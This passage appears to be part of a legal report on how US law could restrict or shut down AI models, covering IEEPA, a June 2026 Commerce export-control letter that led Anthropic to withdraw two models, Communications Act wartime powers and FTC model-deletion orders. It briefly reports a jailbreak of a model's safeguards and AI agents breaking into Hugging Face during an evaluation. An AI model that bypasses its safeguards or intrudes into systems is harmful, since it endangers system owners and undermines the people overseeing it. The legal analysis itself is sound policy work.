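That reply has three weaknesses. The appeals court deferred to the Treasury's interpretation of the statute, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way. Nichols also criticised the Treasury's rule for going beyond the plain meaning of the statute. The court in Philadelphia thought it irrelevant whether TikTok videos existed before anyone used the app, because shutting down such a large platform would plainly threaten the free exchange of information. A court might view a ban on a model with millions of foreign users the same way. The government could answer that TikTok users exchange information with each other, whereas a model's users mostly exchange it with a machine.

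A chatbot that explains a poem supplies information, but an agent that logs into a computer, runs programs and moves files performs a service, even though it works by producing text. Few people would call that work informational material if a foreign customer hired an American technician to do it remotely. The government would therefore have a much better case for cutting off foreign access to agents than to chatbots, although many developers sell both under the same subscription.

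The reason for the order could also decide the outcome under Nichols's test. If officials wanted to stop foreign hackers from using the model to break into hospital networks, their goal would be to stop the intrusions. The loss of ordinary conversations would be incidental, and the order might be upheld. If they feared that foreigners would learn from the model how to make a virus, their goal would be to stop the export of information, which the exception forbids unless one of its exclusions applies. Under the test used in Philadelphia, both orders would be hard to defend because both would stop the same conversations.

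The personal communications exception is a weaker defence for a developer. A conversation with a model probably isn't "personal", since only one side is a person. Payment also weakens the defence. Nichols disregarded the money TikTok made because TikTok only carried other people's messages. With a hosted model, the developer supplies one side of the conversation and the subscriber pays for it, so something of value passes between the participants. A free version of the model would avoid the payment problem, but the conversation would still have a person on only one side.

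The president's power over subscriptions probably depends on how the law treats the model's outputs. Restrictions on payment were one of the reasons Congress passed the Berman Amendment. In an earlier decision that Nichols followed, an appeals court used a rule that allowed imports but made buyers pay into a blocked account as an example of unlawful indirect regulation. The Treasury's rules for Iran also allow people to prepay for subscriptions to widely circulated magazines. If a model's answers are protected information, the president could not avoid the exception by freezing the subscription fees. If they are a made-to-order service, a subscription is an ordinary contract with a foreign customer, which IEEPA clearly covers.

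Published weights have the strongest claim to protection. The file is finished before anyone downloads it, and everyone receives the same copy, so neither the Treasury's rule about unfinished materials nor the distinction between mass-produced and made-to-order materials helps the government. In 1994 Congress listed CD-ROMs, then a common way to distribute software, among the protected materials. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

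The government would respond that weights are more like a machine part than a publication, because nobody reads hundreds of billions of numbers to learn what they mean, as people do with source code. The items on Congress's list all contain something for a person to read, watch or hear, and courts often interpret a general term by the examples that follow it. The Treasury also says the exception does not cover software subject to export controls, but that may not help the government with published weights, because those controls generally exclude freely available software. A court could go either way, but the developer's case seems somewhat better, since the statute protects "information" as well as informational materials, and a file of numbers is information even if only a computer can use it.

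### Foreign technology and cloud customers

Presidents have already applied IEEPA to technology companies in two areas that bear on AI: foreign products in the United States and foreign customers of American cloud companies.

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, declared an emergency over information technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct. It was the basis for the TikTok ban. In January 2021 the Commerce Department set up a permanent process for reviewing such technology, under which it can prohibit a transaction or negotiate safeguards. It added rules for apps in 2023. The Congressional Research Service found that Commerce had not blocked anything under this process by September 2023, and suggested that the two exceptions might be the reason, because they probably limit this process too.

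Commerce first used the process to ban a product in June 2024, when it prohibited the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and gave existing customers about three months before updates had to stop. The government can therefore use IEEPA to withdraw software from the whole American market when the supplier is foreign. Antivirus software is much less like a film or a newspaper than TikTok is. In this respect, a chatbot seems closer to TikTok, and an agent that operates a user's computer seems closer to Kaspersky's software.

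A service run by a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would be a natural target for this process. The developer clearly has an interest in the service, and officials could cite the same worry about data reaching China. Users would argue that answers from servers in China are imports of information. Chinese developers also publish weights, which American companies download and run on their own servers. In that case, the foreign interest may be only copyright and licence terms, and no data needs to go back to China.

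Executive Order 13873 does not cover a model that an American company developed itself. It might cover an American product built on Chinese weights, because the order also applies to technology designed or developed by a company under an adversary's control. In that case, the government could remove an American company's model from the market because of where its weights came from, rather than what the model could do.

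The other use concerns cloud computing. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015 to order the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement that the companies report when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not made it final when Biden left office a year later.

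The proposal would have required cloud companies to check who their customers were, keep records and report the relevant training runs. It would also have let Commerce restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign people, or for customers in particular countries. That power is a modest version of a foreign-access ban, and it shows that officials thought IEEPA allowed them to tell an American company which foreigners it may serve. The proposal covered rented computing power, and restricting that is easier to defend than banning a model's answers, because a rented server is not information. It would not have applied to a developer that only sells access to its model. But a developer with similar records could much more easily obey a foreign-access ban without cutting off everyone else.

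### The four test orders under IEEPA

An attempt at a general shutdown would probably fail. The president could cut off foreign customers, block foreign investors and close the Irish data centre, but 20 million Americans would still have the model.

The government might instead try to sanction the developer itself, as it did with the Holy Land Foundation. Americans could then no longer do business with it, and the model would soon go offline. But the Treasury had found that the charity was raising money for Hamas, which gave Hamas an interest in its funds in general. A developer whose customers include a few undetected hackers holds foreign property only in those accounts. In June 2025 President Trump also narrowed the main order on cyber sanctions so that the Treasury can use it only against foreign people and organisations. He or a later president could reverse that change by signing another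 order, but the law would still require a foreign interest.

IEEPA is best suited to a ban on foreign access. Each account involves a foreign interest, the statute allows an order based on nationality, and the order could take effect at once. The ban would be vulnerable to the informational materials exception, so the government's chances would depend on how it drafted the order. A ban on all foreign use of a chatbot would resemble the TikTok ban, and courts could easily block it too. An order would have a good chance if it stopped customers in one hostile country from using agents and the record showed that the country's hackers had used them for intrusions. The president could go further and close accounts that intelligence agencies had traced to particular hackers, because few judges would see that as a threat to the free exchange of information.

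IEEPA is a poor basis for ordering a developer to take down model weights. A developer that posts its own weights on an American website owns the file, and a foreign interest arises only when someone abroad downloads it. The president could at most try to stop those downloads, which is where IEEPA's exception for informational materials is strongest. Such an order would also leave the file available to Americans, any of whom could send it abroad within minutes.

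IEEPA gives the president even less basis for ordering a company to stop using a model internally. The company has no foreign customers for the model, and its foreign employees don't gain a property interest in it merely by working on it. If the model were running in the Irish data centre, the president could forbid the company to use that building, but the company could move the work to Ohio. The threat may also be domestic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own evaluation, so a president would have struggled to describe the danger as foreign.

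## Whether export control law reaches a hosted model: the June 2026 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law, and within hours the company withdrew its two newest models from every customer in the world. No president has used the DPA or IEEPA to get an AI model withdrawn. The letter only required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, but the company could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it cut off everyone. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful, because Commerce withdrew it after 18 days.

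### From release to restoration

Anthropic first shared its Mythos model in April 2026, with a small group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding security flaws in software to distribute more widely, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic launched two new models on 9 June, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 was limited to selected partners. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with safeguards meant to stop it from answering questions about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects.

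The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the text. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening and left its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, was among those who lost access.

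Company staff and officials then negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting more than 100 American institutions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The exemption covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

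On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It added filters to Fable 5 that block more cybersecurity tasks, and accepted that an older model would handle some ordinary coding requests for a while. It also promised the government access to future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

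### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and about what happened before the letter.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's account, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He also said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

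Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the American and British governments and several private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a general method of defeating them. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and did not mention an earlier request to withdraw the model.

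Both descriptions of the demonstration could be accurate. A tester who gets a few harmless results past a filter has also shown that the filter can fail, and officials may have worried about what a more skilled attacker would get. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the question. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether they had given the company a chance to act voluntarily. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and why Commerce had left them alone.

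### How export controls work

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes as the permanent legal basis for the government's export rules. The previous statute, from 1979, had lapsed for long periods, and presidents had kept the rules in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA. Since 2018, Commerce has only had to show that something covered by the rules is going to a foreign place or person. It does not need a declared emergency or proof that a foreigner has an interest in any property.

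The rules apply to "items", which are goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* makes nearly every item in the United States subject to the rules, but this only means that the Bureau has jurisdiction over it. A company needs a licence only if another rule requires one for that item, destination or user. For example, a kitchen chair is subject to the rules, but a company can ship one to Norway without a licence.

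An export is usually "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A company also makes an export, called a *deemed export*, when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. The Brazilian engineer in Ohio would count as a foreign person if he had a temporary work visa, but not if he had a green card.

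A company "releases" technology or source code only if it lets a foreign person inspect an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code, or passes the technology or code on in speech or writing.

BIS normally adds licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can also send an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, and the letter is usually secret. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic took a familiar form but was far broader, because it covered all foreigners.

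### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited as section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which is part of the 2018 Act, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Commerce can clearly impose them by letter. But the text, as FindLaw reproduces it, allows these controls only on technology that the government has "identified" through a process involving several departments. That process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work, and it must include a public comment period.

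The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this process. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, partly answered them at a budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter had not undergone an interagency review and had not needed one, because is-informed letters do not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be true, but the members were asking how the government identifies a technology, which is a separate requirement.

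Commerce could argue that an interim control would be of little use if it had to wait for public comment. The statute doesn't quite support this, because it describes interim controls as one way to control technology that the government has already identified. On that reading, they apply after a technology is identified and before a full rule is published. The first ground probably fails unless some earlier process had identified models like these. Section 4817 also bars Commerce from controlling anything that IEEPA's informational materials exception protects, so parts of the argument over TikTok would come up again.

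Section 744.22 avoids the problem of identification because it applies to any item subject to the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2021 to carry out Congress's instruction to control exports connected with foreign military intelligence (*Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, 2021). BIS may require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. It reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's right to apply for a licence was of little use. Lutnick eventually restored access by narrowing and then withdrawing the requirement.

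Either ground supports the order only if the model is an item the rules cover and a user's access to it counts as an export. The second ground also requires a sufficient link to military intelligence.

### Whether the model is a controlled item

Model weights fit the export rules well because they are files that someone can copy and send abroad. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit". In January 2025 the Biden administration added some model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind that rule. Commerce still has some authority over weights, because section 744.22(b) does not require an item to be on the list.

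Lutnick's letter, though, named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown believes this may be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The 2018 Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The regulations' definition of technology mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it could not have meant AI models of this kind.

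A court would be unlikely to overturn the letter over this label. Commerce can reasonably say that a model consists of its weights and the software that runs them, and that both are in the United States. But under that definition, Commerce has to show that the weights or the software reach the user.

Anthropic might have argued that the models were exempt as published software. The regulations do not cover software that a company has made available to the public, for example through subscriptions open to anyone, without restricting its further distribution. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a plausible defence. It seems weak, since Fable's subscribers could buy answers but not the model, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public. The defence would also be awkward to combine with Anthropic's better argument, that the model never leaves its servers.

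### Whether answering a prompt is an export

A customer in Berlin who uses Fable 5 receives the model's answers but not its weights. BIS had considered similar arrangements three times and had never treated remote use of software as an export of that software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) told a company that rented out computing power over the internet that its service was not subject to the export rules, because the company was not sending its customers any goods, software or technology. The company therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationalities. In 2011 BIS added that a cloud provider needed no deemed-export licence for the foreign technicians who ran its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

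The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case closest to a hosted model. A company wanted foreign customers to use all the functions of its software on American servers without downloading it. The opinion found "no export of software", because the customer sent in data and received processed data in return. But it said there "may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when.

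These opinions do not bind BIS completely. Each depends on the facts the company supplied, and under the regulations nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a ruling that an item is subject to the rules. BIS can also change its interpretation. But the opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter, and Mayer Brown says companies had relied on them widely. Courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own regulations, but less readily when the reading is new and contradicts what the agency has told an industry for years. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

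For a foreign person inside the United States, Commerce has to show that a release occurred. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights or code.

The rule on object code further weakens the government's position. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. The definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code", so a company in Ohio can give a Brazilian colleague a complete working program in object code without making a deemed export. It would be odd if letting him use a program that stays on the company's server were more restricted. The rule does not help with the customer in Berlin, because sending object code out of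 the country is an export. In that case, the developer has to rely on the fact that it sends no code at all.

Commerce could reply that access gives foreigners another way to obtain the model, through *distillation*. Someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy that behaves similarly. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. Harvard Law Review answers that the rules exempt object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. Because distillation takes so many questions, it may justify limits on suspicious accounts that send millions of them, but not on ordinary users.

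A rule on software keys that BIS added in December 2024 might help the government more. Under this rule, keys that "allow users the ability to use" software need the same export licence as the software. Commerce could argue that a developer exports such a key when it gives a customer in Berlin the credentials to use a model, and the rule's literal wording could cover that. But the rule seems to be written for customers who have a copy of the software and need a key to unlock it. If it covered every login to an online service, BIS would have reversed its 2014 opinion without mentioning it.

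Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat the model's answers as the export. Suppose a user in Berlin gets Fable 5 to write code that exploits a flaw in hospital software. The code leaves the United States, so it is an export in the ordinary sense of the word. If the code is also information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, it is controlled technology. The 2014 opinion's remark about technology allows this reading.

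This theory is more convincing than the others, but it covers only dangerous answers, and most of what a public model writes is harmless. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not mention the model's answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build. A licence requirement for cybersecurity work alone would have been easier to defend. Anthropic could have met it by tightening its filters, which is roughly what it did to get Fable 5 back.

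### Whether a rule about military intelligence can cover every foreigner

Section 744.22, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as a group of heavily restricted countries that includes Iran and North Korea. It defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or the national guard, and lists Russia's GRU among its examples.

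Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern about these organisations "a factual basis in public record". The rule applies to such organisations wherever they are, so it would cover a GRU officer who opened an account in Norway.

It is much harder to see how the rule covers everyone else in Norway. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports", and a requirement that applies to every foreigner is not specific in any ordinary sense. Commerce would rely on the word "diversion". A harmless-looking buyer may pass goods on, and a developer can't tell which of its millions of accounts belongs to a front for a foreign army. Officials did have at least one ordinary diversion concern. Semafor reported that they thought some of Anthropic's Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too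 close to China.

But a concern about one partner supports a licence requirement only for that partner. To justify the whole letter, Commerce would have to say that giving access to any foreign person carries an unacceptable risk, whether the person is a Canadian programmer, a tester at the UK's AI Security Institute or one of Anthropic's own researchers. If so, the list of countries in section 744.22 hardly limits the power. Mayer Brown call the worldwide reach "without precedent". The first ground does not solve this problem, because section 4817 requires Commerce to consider restricted countries and likely users when deciding how strict a control should be.

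A judge might still tolerate a blanket ban for a few days while the developer identified suspicious accounts. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government about foreign spies, and a hostile intelligence service could do a lot of damage in that time. That reasoning gets weaker each week the ban continues, and Lutnick's letter had no end date.

Commerce could also use section 744.6 of the regulations, which restricts what Americans may do to help certain foreign users, whether or not access is an export. BIS said in its 2009 opinion that this section could apply to cloud computing, even though the service itself was not subject to the rules, if the company knew it was helping someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. Since 2021 the section has also covered some support for foreign military intelligence. An order under it would suit a hosted model better because it could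 treat access as a service. But the order would reach only customers with a link to those activities, and section 744.6 would not justify a ban on Canadians any more than section 744.22 would.

If the case had gone to judgment, Commerce would probably have lost on whether it could cut off ordinary foreign users. It had a stronger case for controlling the weights, including access by foreign employees who work with them directly, and for cutting off users connected to the listed intelligence services.

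### The Legion lawsuit and Kessler's testimony

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued over the letter, though Anthropic itself did not. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It relied on Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

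According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would have been difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from that statute, including from the provisions that Judge Lin used against the Pentagon. Legion would have had to rely on the Constitution or on the courts' older power to stop officials from exceeding their authority. To win on the second ground, a challenger generally has to show that the agency clearly went beyond what Congress allowed, not just that it explained itself badly. Legion's argument that access is not an export could have met that test, but a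 complaint that Lutnick gave no reasons probably could not.

The court never decided any of this. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

At the July hearing, Kessler did not suggest that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that Commerce had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. He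 did not describe what the centre had found.

Another member, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". BIS evidently believes it could send another such letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

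### How a ban on foreigners became a general shutdown

Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic could not separate American users from everyone else on a Friday evening. Commerce had not ordered Anthropic to cut Americans off. The regulations would not have allowed it to, because under them a transfer of software or technology between two people in the United States is not an export if neither is a foreign person.

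If one in twenty of the Californian developer's 20 million US subscribers is a foreign person, the developer has to block a million people without knowing who they are. If it blocks only those who look foreign, it will miss some, and a wilful violation of the 2018 Act can mean up to 20 years in prison. It can be sure of complying only by blocking all 20 million. BIS contributed to this problem in 2009 by telling cloud companies that they need not ask about nationality, so a developer that followed its advice would have no nationality records.

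The developer could have blocked the million foreign subscribers and kept serving the other 19 million if it had already checked its users' passports and green cards and known where they were. Location mattered because the letter covered "any destination worldwide", which included an American working in Berlin. For individual accounts, the order would then have been only a ban on foreign access, as presented.

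Business customers are harder to check. A company like Legion buys access for its staff and builds the model into a product for its own clients. The developer has no direct relationship with most of those people, so it would need every business customer to check them and vouch for the results. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June offered a simpler method by approving whole organisations together with their foreign employees. Approved organisations don't have to sort their staff, but approval takes time and lets the government choose which businesses may use the model.

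Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need to check users' nationality. The checks would cost money and many users would resent them, but they would make another letter much less disruptive.

A longer deadline would have helped too. With a month's notice, Anthropic might have verified enough customers to keep the models running for them. But foreign access would have continued for that month, which Commerce would have been very unlikely to accept if it believed hostile spies were about to use the model.

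### The four test orders under export control law

Export control law does not authorise a general shutdown. The government could still cause a temporary one by sending a letter like Lutnick's to a developer that cannot verify its users, and the developer might not get a ruling in time to prevent the damage. If officials admitted that a shutdown was their purpose, that would be good evidence of pretext.

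Export control law fits a foreign-access ban better than any other order, but it still fits poorly when the model is hosted. Commerce would have a stronger case if it limited the ban to users linked to the countries in section 744.22, or to answers that contain controlled technology. Its case is much stronger when the developer wants to move the weights themselves. If the developer copied them to its data centre in Ireland, that would plainly be an export, and Commerce could require a licence if it found a real risk of diversion.

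Whether export control law can keep model weights offline depends mostly on timing. Once a developer has posted weights on a public website without restrictions, they count as published and the regulations no longer apply to them, so a letter sent afterwards would have no legal force. A letter sent before publication has a better chance, because unpublished weights are still subject to the regulations and putting them online would send them abroad. The developer would answer that the exception for published material protects the act of publishing.

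Commerce could also change the exception. In 2020 it did this for files that a machine can use to make a firearm, which remain subject to the rules even when someone posts them online. A similar rule for dangerous weights would let the government order a developer to stop offering them. Developers would challenge the rule under the First Amendment.

Export control law mostly cannot stop a company from using its own model internally. When American staff in California run a model on their own company's servers, nothing goes abroad and no foreign person receives anything. Commerce could restrict foreign employees who handle the weights, since Harvard Law Review accepts that giving them access is probably a release of technology. Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and losing such employees could slow a company's work considerably. But the remaining staff could keep the model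 running, and Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

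## Closing communication facilities and consumer-protection orders

Two other laws could in principle remove a model that has no foreign users or investors. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communication facilities in some emergencies. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency, act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has used this law to make companies delete AI models because of how the companies obtained their data, not because the models were dangerous.

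### What the president can close

Section 606 has the title *War powers of President* in the U.S. Code. Some writers call it section 706, its number in the Act. Its two main powers apply under different conditions.

Under subsection (c), the president may close any radio station and have its equipment removed after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any other national emergency. The president may also do this to any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

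Subsection (d) lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment, but only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States"; an ordinary national emergency is not enough. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

Under either subsection, the president must consider the step necessary for national security or defense. The president can let a government department use or control a facility instead of closing it, but the government must then pay the owner just compensation. An owner who rejects the president's figure receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. The section does not provide compensation for closure alone, so a developer whose data centre the government had shut would have to argue that the Constitution entitled it to payment.

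### Wartime use and the "kill switch" debate

The Justice Department (1941) advised in a June 1941 opinion that the president could close any radio station after proclaiming a national emergency. On 10 December, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations. President Truman revoked it in 1947. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore not quite right that no president has used subsection (c).

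Congress added the power over wires in January 1942. A congressional report on the bill noted that the president could take over both wire and radio systems during the First World War, but that this authority had lapsed.

In 2010 there was a public argument about whether subsection (d) lets a president shut down the internet. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins had proposed a bill that would let the president order emergency measures to protect critical networks, and critics called it an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that existing law already let a president take over or close communication networks, and that their bill would make this less likely. After Egypt's government cut off the country's internet in January 2011, the senators introduced a new version stating that no federal official could shut down the internet. Congress passed neither version.

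Read literally, the section supports an internet kill switch fairly strongly, because internet traffic travels mostly through cables and "any facility" has no obvious limit. But Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs in 1942, and a judge might want clearer words before letting a president shut off a whole country's internet. Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* reports that Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group later proposed amending the section. The section remains in force, and JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls its powers "sweeping and perhaps troubling".

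### Whether a data centre is covered

Subsection (c) is the easier one to trigger, but it fits a data centre poorly. Computer chips emit weak radiation at frequencies within the range, so a server meets half of the definition of a covered device. The other half requires that the device be usable for navigation. Reason (2019) reads the law as covering anything that emits radio waves, even a heart implant, but that reading leaves out the navigation condition. Congress added the condition in 1951 to deal with equipment an enemy might navigate by, such as a transmitter that bombers could follow to a city, and nobody can navigate by a server's stray emissions. A government lawyer could argue that a server aids navigation when its model gives directions, but that has little to do with Congress's concern.

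Subsection (d) is a closer fit. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services "incidental to" sending signals by wire or cable. A data centre's routers and cable connections serve this purpose. The developer would answer that the chips running the model produce answers at one end of the line rather than carry anyone's messages, and that a newspaper doesn't become a wire facility because its reporters telephone readers. A court might well accept that distinction and still let the president close the connections, which would be enough to take a hosted model offline.

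The requirement of war is then the main obstacle. It prevents the president from using the power in response to American criminals or laboratory accidents unless the country is at war. The section does not expressly require the closure to relate to the war, so a president might use an unrelated conflict as the trigger, though a judge would probably be suspicious of that.

A closure would also stop services unrelated to the model. The section refers to facilities and equipment, not programs, and developers often rent space in data centres that also run hospital records, payroll systems and online shops. If the developer also had servers elsewhere, the model might keep running while the hospital's records were offline. The Californian developer with four-fifths of its computing in Ohio and the rest in Ireland could keep a slower service going from Ireland, where the president has no power to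 close facilities.

Taking control of a data centre would be more precise than closing it. A department could switch off the servers running the model and leave everything else on. That would resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills, except that the president could cite a statute, and the government would owe compensation.

The Institute for Law & AI considers subsection (c) unlikely to be used for overseeing AI, because this would be unprecedented and courts might not apply the subsection to AI systems. It does not assess subsection (d). Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, reject the whole Communications Act as a basis for making developers submit models for government review. They think this would stretch the Act in a way that courts "would likely not condone". They seem right about a review system, since section 606 contains nothing like one. Their objection is weaker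 against a wartime closure, which the section expressly allows.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC's power needs neither a war nor an emergency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", which covers nearly any commercial AI product. As the Institute for Law & AI sets out, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
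2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

If criminals used a hosted model to break into hospital networks, patients who missed treatment would suffer a substantial injury that they couldn't avoid, because they never chose the model. The developer would argue that the criminals caused the harm and that the benefits outweigh it, because millions of people use the model for ordinary work. The argument about benefits gets harder to answer as the model becomes more popular. The FTC would have a much easier case against a small product that people buy mainly to write scam emails.

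A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A developer that advertised safeguards it knew were failing would be an obvious target for enforcement. But the natural remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, so the developer might be able to correct its website and keep selling the model.

### Orders to delete models

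The FTC has gone further where companies obtained data improperly, ordering them to delete algorithms built from it. The first such order came in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), and required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data it had improperly collected from Facebook users. Lawyers call the remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits.

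In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, for example, the photo-storage app company Everalbum agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had built from users' uploads, along with the photos it had kept from closed accounts. Mintz reports that it had 90 days to destroy the models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on automatically and could not be turned off. The FTC also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them.

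The remedy can therefore eliminate every copy of a model, including the developer's own, which none of the other powers is designed to do. If a developer trained its newest model on private conversations after promising not to, the FTC could follow the Everalbum settlement closely. Deletion was justified in these cases because the company should never have had the data, and that reason does not apply to a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants have since extended the remedy beyond improperly obtained data. Everalbum agreed to its terms, so the settlement did not test whether a court would impose them on a developer that contested them.

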